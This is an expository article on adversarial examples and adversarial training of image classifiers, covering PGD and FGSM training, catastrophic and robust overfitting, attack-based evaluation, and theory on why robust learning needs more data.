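# Robust overfitting and the slow rise of robust accuracy in adversarially trained image classifiers

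## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more resistant to small changes chosen by an attacker to fool them. At each training step, a program alters the images in the most damaging way it can find, and the classifier learns from the altered versions. This greatly improves accuracy under attack, but that accuracy remains well below accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of new images correctly, but ordinary classifiers score close to 0% when an attacker may alter the images slightly. The most robust classifier in the comparison labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under the same kind of attack.

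### Classifiers, loss and overfitting

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each possible label. Its prediction is the label with the highest score. In a neural network, the scores depend on millions of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. Training adjusts θ using images that people have labelled.

The training program uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the network is on a given image. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if p is 0.01, it is about 4.6. The program computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change if each parameter rose a little, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of that step. An epoch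 is one pass through all the training images.

A network can memorize its training images, so researchers measure its accuracy on a separate test set that plays no part in training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, divided equally among ten classes such as airplane, frog and ship (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). A model overfits when it keeps improving on the training images while getting worse on new ones.

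Large neural networks mostly avoid the bad overfitting that classical statistics suggests for models with far more parameters than they need. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes the usual pattern: networks reach zero error on the training set, and their performance on test images typically keeps improving afterwards. A related pattern, double descent, appears as networks get bigger. Test error first falls, then rises around the size at which a network can only just fit its training data, then falls again. A common but still incomplete explanation is that a very large network can fit the same data in a huge number of ways, and training by small gradient steps tends to find a fairly smooth one. In practice, people train for as long as they can, and the best version saved along the way usually comes from the end of the run. In adversarial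 training, however, accuracy under attack on new images often falls late in the run, which Rice and colleagues call robust overfitting.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they also compared these changes with random noise. They added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and still got correct answers on 51% of the images. Changes about one-sixteenth as large, computed to mislead a network, brought its accuracy to 0%, so the direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size.

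The problem only makes sense with a limit on the attacker, who could otherwise replace a picture of a frog with a picture of a ship. The perturbation set Δ contains all the changes the attacker may make. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful attack on an image x with correct label y as a change δ in Δ that makes the classifier's top label for x + δ differ from y. Researchers try to choose Δ so that no change in it alters the correct label. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ ball, which contains every change that alters each pixel value by at most a fixed amount ε.

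The standard limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. A computer stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually divide these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 lets each number move up or down by at most eight of the original levels, or about 3% of the full range. For example, a pixel with the values (200, 120, 40) may become (208, 112, 48), but its red value may not reach 209.

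That is a small change to one pixel, but the attacker may change every pixel at once. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high with three colours, so it holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and the attacker can change each one separately. Counting only whole-number levels, each value has up to 17 options. A single image therefore has up to 17^3,072 altered versions, a number with about 3,780 digits, which is too many for any training program to go through.

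Some experiments instead use the ℓ2 ball, which limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. This allows a change of about 2.3 levels in every one of the 3,072 values, or a large change to a few pixels.

Neither set realistically describes what attackers do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but defend the approach because a precise limit makes claims testable. They argue that a classifier that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, though one that withstands them may still fail against those attacks. They also recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the network, including its parameters. Security researchers have long made the same assumption about ciphers, because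 a defence that depends on nobody learning how it works is fragile.

CIFAR-10 is the main testing ground, but four other datasets recur in the research:

- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images for each. The usual limit is again 8/255.
- SVHN consists of house numbers from Google Street View. In the 32 × 32 version that *Maxout Networks* (2013) used, the task is to name the digit in the centre.
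- MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Researchers often allow changes of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 limit, because the digits are almost pure black and white and stay readable.
- ImageNet, in the version that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe, has more than a million web photographs in 1,000 categories. The usual limit is 4/255.

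### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set adversarial training a harder goal:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in square brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change δ that makes the loss as large as possible for one image x with label y. The rest is the trainer's problem of choosing θ to make this worst-case loss small on average. If the value of the whole expression were close to zero, almost no image would have a permitted change that could fool the classifier, whether or not anyone had thought of that attack.

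The average is over all the images the classifier might meet, but the trainer has only a finite sample of them. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network either, so the trainer uses the worst change that a practical search finds.

The training program takes a batch of images, attacks each one, computes the loss on the attacked versions and adjusts θ to reduce it. This might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst change to each image depends on θ. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case image does give the right direction for adjusting θ. Neural networks are not quite smooth, and the search finds the worst case only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

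### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It again uses the gradient of the loss, but this time with respect to the pixel values, with θ held fixed. Each step has this form:

new δ = project( old δ + α × sign(gradient) )

Here α is the step size. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, and projection moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) used typical settings for CIFAR-10 training, with ten steps, α = 2/255, ε = 8/255 and a random starting change within the limit.

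Suppose three pixels have values of 120, 37 and 3, with ε = 8 and α = 2, all in levels out of 255. A random start of δ = (+3, −7, −2) changes the pixel values to 123, 30 and 1. If the gradient of the loss there is (0.8, −0.002, −0.4), its signs are (+1, −1, −1), so the step changes δ to (+5, −9, −4). The second entry now exceeds the limit, so projection moves it back to −8. The third would give a pixel value of −1, which is below the minimum of 0, so the program sets that pixel to 0 and the entry to −3. The result is δ = (+5, −8, −3), with pixel values of 125, 29 and 0. The program then computes a new gradient at this altered image and repeats.

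Before projection, the step moved both values by two levels, although the second value's gradient was 400 times smaller. This is deliberate, because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, and moving one value less does not allow another to move more. The quickest way to raise the loss is therefore to move every value, even those that affect it only slightly.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

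### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the gap

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack. It can't be higher than clean accuracy on the same images, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. Many papers instead report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy.

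Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers that Bunzel examined under the ℓ∞ limit averaged 87.49% clean accuracy, about 7.6 points below ordinary networks with the same or a similar design.

Researchers can also measure robust accuracy on attacked training images. The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images. A network that withstands PGD on 90% of its training images and 50% of the test images has a gap of 40 percentage points. A large gap means that much of the network's resistance to attacks on its training images does not carry over to new images.

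### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Croce and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Researchers instead estimate it by attacking the classifier. A successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that image, but after an unsuccessful one, a better attack might still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

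In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, for example, one network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 50.0% robust accuracy on test images under seven-step PGD, the attack they had used in training. The same network's robust accuracy was only 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the standard test, and ran it on published defences. Of 49 networks without random components, 13 had robust accuracy more than ten points lower than reported. One fell from 66.9% to 26.93% and another from 31.4% to zero, while a network from Mądry's group fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

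Some of these defences had only made the search harder. When a network is extremely confident, the cross-entropy loss becomes so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no gradient to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its answers. On one network, a refined form of PGD using the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 79.67%, while the four attacks together reduced it to 40.22%.

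*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) argues that when researchers test a classifier with several attacks, they should count an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. If two attacks each fool a classifier on 30% of images, with no overlap, reporting either attack alone would suggest 70% robust accuracy, when the true figure is at most 40%. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes checking the attack itself by altering the defence so that it is certainly vulnerable, then running the same attack on it. If the attack fails on the altered defence, it is too weak to support any claim about the original.

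Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and mathematical proofs can give a lower bound. One MNIST network still classified 93.96% of test images correctly under Croce and Hein's attacks, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. Such close agreement is unusual because proofs often greatly understate robustness, especially for networks that were not trained with a proof in mind. Carlini and colleagues also note that such a proof applies only to the specific images it was computed for, not to new ones.

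A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion tries. Anyone who hopes to make AI systems reliable by training them on their failures therefore needs to know whether such training also fixes the failures nobody has found. Researchers can measure this in image classifiers.

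## 2013 to 2017: from training on one attack to training on the worst case

### The first training methods

The first researchers to train networks on adversarial examples mainly wanted better accuracy on ordinary images. Szegedy and colleagues used a slow search to find the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They kept a pool of the resulting examples, continually replaced part of it, and mixed it with the original MNIST digits during training. Clean accuracy rose above 98.8%, compared with about 98.7% for a network of the same size trained with dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. They reported no gain in robust accuracy.

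Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

attacked image = x + ε × sign(gradient)

FGSM is PGD with one step of size ε, starting from the unchanged image. Goodfellow et al. expected one step to be enough because they thought networks behave almost linearly. Take a linear classifier with one weight for each of n pixels, where the weights have an average size of m. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score raises it by ε × m × n. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, ε = 0.25 and m = 0.05, that comes to 9.8. The combined effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly. On one that distinguished 3s from 7s, it cut accuracy from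 98.4% to 1%.

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a larger network, giving equal weight to the loss on each original digit and on its FGSM version. Accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.25 rose from 10.6% to 82.1%. Training on random changes of the same size raised accuracy to only 13.8%, because the effects of random pixel changes on the score mostly cancel out. The network was tested on the same attack it had trained on, so the 82.1% figure is weak evidence of its accuracy under other attacks.

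### A fixed stock of examples, or a new search at every step

The most damaging change to an image depends on the network's parameters, which change throughout training. The simplest way to use adversarial examples, computing one for each training image and adding them all to the dataset before training as usual, doesn't account for this. Examples computed on one network can be nearly harmless to another. When Mądry and colleagues tested their wide CIFAR-10 network on PGD images computed on an ordinarily trained copy, it classified 86.0% correctly, 1.3 points below its clean accuracy. It classified 50.0% correctly when the images were computed on the network itself.

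A fixed set of adversarial examples therefore becomes less effective as the network trains. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this by computing new examples from the current parameters throughout training, and later methods did the same. The network can then no longer succeed by memorizing a list of attacked images, but it can still learn patterns specific to the attack that produces them, as often happens with FGSM.

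### Label leaking

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) extended one-step adversarial training to ImageNet. One network trained with FGSM had 76.6% accuracy on clean images but 88.7% under FGSM at ε = 8/255, apparently because the attack was making the images easier to classify.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, then changes almost every pixel by exactly ε in a pattern that depends on that label. They believed the network had learned to infer the label from this pattern. The effect disappeared when they used a one-step attack that pushed the image towards the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability, without using the correct label.

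That change did not make the network robust to stronger attacks. A network trained on the least-likely-label attack kept about 74% accuracy against it at ε = 16/255, but a multi-step version of the same attack reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, but saw no benefit and suspected that much larger networks might be necessary.

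### Catastrophic overfitting

Mądry and colleagues found a more extreme case on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Their wide network, trained with FGSM, had 90.3% accuracy on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM attack and 0.0% under seven-step PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tracked this failure during training and named it catastrophic overfitting. Training with FGSM at first produces a reasonably robust network, but then accuracy under PGD falls to 0% within a couple of epochs, even on the training images. The network has learned to resist only FGSM. In robust overfitting, by contrast, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

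In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured the collapse on CIFAR-10 test images. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have thought the network had improved.

They traced the failure to FGSM's assumption that the gradient stays the same throughout the perturbation set. The attack measures the gradient once, at the unchanged image, then moves as far as the limit allows, so it finds the worst change only if that assumption holds. Early in training it nearly does. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. But training lowers the loss only where FGSM lands. The network can achieve this by becoming less sensitive across the whole perturbation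 set, as intended, or by changing the shape of the loss so that it rises a short way from the image and falls again before the limit. In the second case, FGSM steps past the peak, while PGD, with its smaller steps, can stop on it.

To track this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. It dropped sharply at the collapse. Wong and colleagues had seen another sign of the same thing. The changes PGD found tended to be well inside the limit on collapsed networks, but were mostly close to it on robust networks.

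Wong and colleagues instead thought the collapse happened because FGSM's perturbations lacked variety, since it changes each pixel by the full ε or not at all. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD and then increasing every pixel's change to the full ±ε. Training on these images gave 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Variety therefore seems to matter little, provided the search finds a change that really is damaging.

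### Repairs to one-step training

Researchers kept trying to fix one-step training because it takes little compute. Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point in the perturbation set and used a step size of 10/255. Their CIFAR-10 network trained in 12 minutes and reached 46.06% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Seven-step PGD training with the same general speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%.

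The random start mostly delays the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it failed completely at ε = 10/255. They argue that it helps by making the average change smaller, which makes FGSM's assumption more accurate. Consistent with this, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did almost as well as FGSM with a random start at ε = 8/255 (45.35% against 45.60%, both with early stopping). *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead credits the random start with helping the network recover after a collapse. In its experiments, FGSM without a random start also produced a robust network if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

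Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, attribute catastrophic overfitting to the fact that FGSM moves pixels that barely affect the loss as far as the important ones. If the gradient is spread evenly over 30 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values and is negligible elsewhere, the angle between the FGSM change and the gradient is about 84 degrees. They found that gradients became concentrated in fewer values as the collapse began. Their method, ℓp-FGSM, moves pixels with small gradients less, by an amount it adjusts for each image.

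They compared it with plain FGSM, FGSM with a random start (RS-FGSM), and N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise and does not clip the result to the limit. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three training runs.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy, ε = 16/255 | AutoAttack accuracy, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.89% | 0.00% | 74.61% | 0.00% |
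| RS-FGSM | 80.14% | 35.77% | 69.20% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.73% | 41.65% | 52.89% | 22.50% |
| ℓp-FGSM | 79.81% | 42.43% | 58.43% | 25.89% |

At both limits, the network with the highest clean accuracy has no robustness. Plain FGSM does work for smaller changes, reaching 61.58% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The RS-FGSM result at 8/255 looks fragile because Mehouachi and Jabari elsewhere report 0.00% under PGD for the same method and limit. AutoAttack is normally a harder test than PGD, so the two figures presumably come from different training runs, some of which collapsed.

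Early stopping makes even plain FGSM training partly effective. Mehouachi and Jabari quote results from the FastAT Benchmark, a 2026 comparison by Pan and Yao that keeps each network's best checkpoint on held-out images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FGSM reached 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best one-step method reached 50.10%. PGD training reached 50.49% with parameters averaged over the run and 44.33% without averaging. One-step training can therefore come close to multi-step training, but it needs checking against a stronger attack than the one used in training.

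### PGD as a stand-in for all gradient-based attacks

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues wanted a defence that did not depend on guessing which attack would come next. Their min-max objective requires a low loss under every permitted change, so they needed a search that would reliably find a change close to the worst one. This looked hopeless in principle, because a neural network's loss can have many separate peaks within the perturbation set, and PGD climbs only to a nearby one.

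They examined the peaks by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. The runs ended at many places, about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, but the final losses for each image were very similar, with no extreme outliers. If nearly all the peaks are about equally high, it hardly matters which one the attack reaches.

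From this they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients, would do much better than PGD. A network that withstood PGD should then withstand all other first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher has to resist only attackers with realistic computing power.

The evidence is limited because a hundred thousand starting points are very few for a space with 3,072 dimensions, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own kind of network, as the accuracy of one of the group's networks under the later AutoAttack was only three percentage points below the reported figure, but it fails for defences that hide their gradients.

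### Larger networks, and the results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues also found that robust classification needs a larger network. A robust classifier has to separate the whole perturbation set around each training image, not just the images, and this can require a much more complicated boundary. Their smallest MNIST network could learn the digits with ordinary training, but when they trained it with PGD, it gave every image the same label. This may explain why Kurakin and colleagues had gained nothing from multi-step training.

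On MNIST at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network had 99.2% clean accuracy but only 6.4% accuracy under FGSM. A large enough network trained with PGD had 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% under Mądry and colleagues' strongest attack, 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. They wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach" and invited others to attack their networks in a public challenge.

MNIST was an unusually easy case, though. The network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of these set pixels below a certain brightness to zero. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so this removes many of the attacker's changes without damaging the digit. It would destroy much of a colour photograph, where pixel values cover the whole range. Even on MNIST, zeroing dark pixels was not enough by itself. When this step was built into a network by hand, without adversarial training,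 PGD fooled the network on every test image.

Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve them, though their own results gave some reason to doubt this. Making the network ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%, even though the wider network fitted the attacked training images better.

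They took the steady fall in the loss on attacked training images as a sign that they were solving the min-max problem, but they could minimize that loss only over their 50,000 training images. They did not publish robust accuracy on those images, so readers could not calculate the robust generalization gap. Still, the falling training loss and low test accuracy suggested that much of the robustness did not carry over to new images. Researchers in 2018 attributed this to a shortage of training data.

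## 2018: a proof that robust learning can need far more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, measured the robust generalization gap that Mądry and colleagues had left unpublished. They used PGD to train a wide residual network, a standard design for image classification, on CIFAR-10, and tracked its accuracy under attack on training and test images. The network withstood the attack on nearly all training images but only 47% of test images, a gap of about 50 percentage points. That 47% was the best published result at the time. Clean accuracy was about 87%. On MNIST the gap was small, and robust test accuracy was around 90%.

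The network was evidently large enough to be robust on 50,000 images, and PGD training could make it robust on them. Schmidt, Mądry and colleagues therefore suspected that a dataset could be large enough for high clean accuracy but too small for high robust accuracy. They proved this for a much simpler kind of data, because nobody can prove it for photographs, whose distribution is unknown.

### Two overlapping clouds of points

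In their Gaussian model, each example is a list of d numbers, which play the part of pixel values. Its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the example itself is

x = y × θ + noise

Here θ is a fixed vector of d numbers that the learner doesn't know. It is unrelated to a network's parameters, which are usually written with the same letter. Its Euclidean length is √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. Each entry has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, so the classes form round clouds centred on θ and −θ.

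Schmidt and colleagues set σ to a small constant times d^(1/4), the fourth root of d. When d is large, the noise in any one entry is then much larger than the signal, but a classifier can combine evidence from all d entries. They proved three results:

- One labelled example is enough, with high probability, to learn a classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy.
- About ε²√d examples, times a constant, are enough for 99% robust accuracy when the attacker may change each entry by up to ε, for ε up to 1/4. If ε is below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is still enough.
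- With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, times another constant, no learning algorithm can expect robust accuracy noticeably above 50%, which is what a classifier gets by always giving the same answer.

The last two results match except for the logarithm. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, while clean accuracy still needs only one example.

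### Where the extra examples go

The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) derive how much data robust learning needs by comparing the sizes of a few terms. The classifier multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results to get the weights w. It labels a new example x by the sign of the score w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. With n training examples, w equals θ plus an error that has standard deviation σ/√n in each entry.

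A new example with the label +1 has an average score of d, because θ·θ = d. The score varies randomly by about σ²√d when n = 1. This variation is well below d as long as σ² is well below √d, which is why the model has σ growing no faster than d^(1/4). So one training example gives good clean accuracy, even though most of w is error.

The classifier is linear, so the attacker's best change is the FGSM one, which removes ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, meaning the sum of the absolute values of its entries. While n is smaller than σ², the error dominates w, so a typical weight has a size of about σ/√n and the ℓ1 norm is about dσ/√n. The score stays positive only if

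d > ε × dσ/√n, or n > ε²σ²

Since σ² is proportional to √d, this gives the ε²√d in the theorem. On an unaltered example, the errors in w mostly cancel out and do little harm. But an attacker can make them all add up in the same direction, so the learner needs more examples to make them smaller.

For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072. Suppose the entries of θ are all +1 or −1, σ = 4 and ε = 0.5. The formula then puts the threshold at about 0.25 × 16 = 4 examples. Working out the averages more exactly gives these approximate results:

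| Training examples | Average score before the attack | Amount the attacker can remove | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | 5,050 | 99.9% | 2% |
| 4 | 3,072 | 2,750 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 16 | 3,072 | 1,790 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With one example, the classifier is almost perfect on unaltered data and almost always wrong under attack.

An ImageNet network typically takes images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, so d = 150,528, which is 49 times as large. If σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), σ² grows sevenfold, and so does the threshold, from about 4 examples to about 28.

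The theorem establishes a scaling law: as d grows, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows without limit relative to the number needed for clean accuracy. The numbers above are not estimates of how many photographs a robust classifier needs. One example is far too few for good clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and ε here is relative to a signal of about 1 per entry, so 8/255 has no direct equivalent. The constants in the proofs are also very loose. At d = 3,072 and ε = 1/4, they guarantee that 222 examples are enough, but the lower bound is less than one example and so rules out nothing, even at ImageNet's size.

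### Why no algorithm avoids the cost

The calculation above covers only one simple classifier, and another might need less data. To rule this out, Schmidt and colleagues treated each entry of θ as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is their average, shrunk towards zero. When n is much smaller than σ², a typical entry of this estimate is about √n/σ, and the largest of the d entries is roughly √(2 log d) times as large.

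If no entry of the estimate exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every example labelled +1 and add it to every example labelled −1. Given only the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can tell them apart, however much computing power went into training it. The attack works when n is below about ε²σ²/log d, which is the lower bound in the theorem.

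The attacker in this proof needs the training data but knows nothing about the classifier. Making the same change to every image in a class is enough, and this works against every learning algorithm. The lower bound therefore also applies without an attacker, if the average of each class shifts by up to ε between training and use. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) reports that Bhagoji and colleagues later extended the result from the ℓ∞ limit to other ℓp limits.

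A simple robust classifier exists in this model, with θ as its weights, and the learner lacks only the data to find it. In some earlier theories, by contrast, certain classification problems have no robust solution even with unlimited data.

Schmidt and colleagues gave two reasons why the bound might not apply to real images. The noise could be much smaller than in the model, or the learning algorithm could start with useful knowledge about images. It would then have to work only for values of θ that resemble real data, rather than for most possible values. Convolutional networks already have some of this knowledge built in, because they detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image.

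### Nearly binary images

If robustness always required this much data, the good results on MNIST would be hard to explain. Schmidt and colleagues therefore studied a second model, the Bernoulli model, in which every entry of an example is either +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite typical patterns, and each entry of an example matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is about d^(−1/4). Each entry alone is unreliable, but one example is again enough for 99% clean accuracy.

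Robustness increases a linear classifier's data needs by a similar amount here, to about √d examples (up to a log factor) when ε is close to τ. If ε is above 3τ, every linear classifier gets at least a sixth of examples wrong under attack, regardless of how much data it has. But a classifier can first round each entry to +1 if it is zero or above, and to −1 otherwise. An attacker who may change entries by less than 1 can't move any of them across zero, so rounding restores the original example. One training example is then enough for robust accuracy too.

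Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network had learned a similar thresholding step. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed far fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1, adding this layer alone gave nearly the best robustness known at the time. Mądry and colleagues' hand-built version had failed, probably because it faced larger changes to the images, since most of their MNIST work used ε = 0.3.

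Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, so success on MNIST was weak evidence that a defence would work on other images. The two models need the same amount of data for clean accuracy but very different amounts for robust accuracy, so good clean accuracy does not predict how hard it will be to get robust accuracy on a dataset.

### Training on smaller datasets

To see whether real images behave the same way, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They kept the classes balanced and made each larger subset contain the smaller ones. They tested every network with 20-step PGD. For each subset size and attack limit, they reported the best result across the training limits and network sizes they tried.

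On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy on adversarial test images took many more training images than reaching it on clean ones. SVHN was the most informative because it has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show where accuracy levels off. Clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, no known method had passed 50% robust accuracy, so the experiments could not show how many images would be enough.

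These results support the general claim that robustness takes more data. They do not test the √d rule, because the experiments varied the number of images but not the number of pixels. They also can't show that a lack of data is the only obstacle on CIFAR-10. Adding images to CIFAR-10 would test this more directly, and researchers began doing so in 2019 with unlabelled images.

### Models in which more data hurts

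In the Gaussian model, more data always helps eventually if ε is small enough. Two papers from 2020 examined larger values of ε. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, used a similar two-cloud model, but limited the size of each weight and used a loss that falls as the score for the correct label rises. They measured this loss on unaltered test examples, so their results concern the clean performance of adversarially trained classifiers, not their robust accuracy.

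They found that the effect of more data depends on how ε compares with μ, the average signal in each entry. When ε is small, more data always lowers the clean loss. When ε is a little below μ, they report double descent as the dataset grows, rather than as the network grows. When ε is at least as large as μ, the loss eventually rises with every added example.

The last case can occur when the attacker can change an entry by more than its signal. The best robust classifier ignores such an entry, but a small sample may overestimate the signal by chance. The classifier then uses the entry, which helps on unaltered data. With more data, the estimate becomes accurate, the classifier drops the entry, and it performs worse on unaltered data.

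Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compared the clean loss of robust and ordinary classifiers in the same setting. When ε is below μ, the gap between the two losses first grows with more data and then shrinks. The growing phase can last arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ. When ε is above μ, the gap keeps growing as data is added.

This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' theorem, which concerns robust accuracy. Their upper bound also assumes that ε is at most a quarter of the typical signal. If an attacker can erase the signal completely, no amount of data can recover the label. But the 2020 results suggest that extra data won't necessarily restore the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, at least when the permitted changes are large.

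### Network size as the missing ingredient

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that being robust on a finite set of images can take a far smaller network than being robust on every image that might turn up. High robust accuracy on the training images is therefore not enough to show that a network is capable of robust classification and only lacks data, although Schmidt and colleagues took it as a sign of this.

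The proof assumes that the two classes are at least a minimum distance apart, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. It shows that a network with about N × d parameters, up to log factors, can be robust on all N training examples with d entries each, and that at least about √(Nd) parameters are necessary. For CIFAR-10, ignoring the constants, these bounds are roughly 150 million and 12,000 parameters.

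Robustness on new examples can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d, even when a flat boundary separates the two classes and makes clean classification easy. A flat boundary can have every example on the correct side and still pass too close to many of them. A boundary that stays far enough from all of them may have to bend in a huge number of places, and a small network can't produce that many bends.

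Images may vary in only k independent ways, with k much smaller than d. Li and colleagues found that a network whose size is exponential in k is then enough, but that some data of this kind still needs exponential size. They conjectured that robust test accuracy is low in practice because networks of practical size have limited power, not because training methods are poor.

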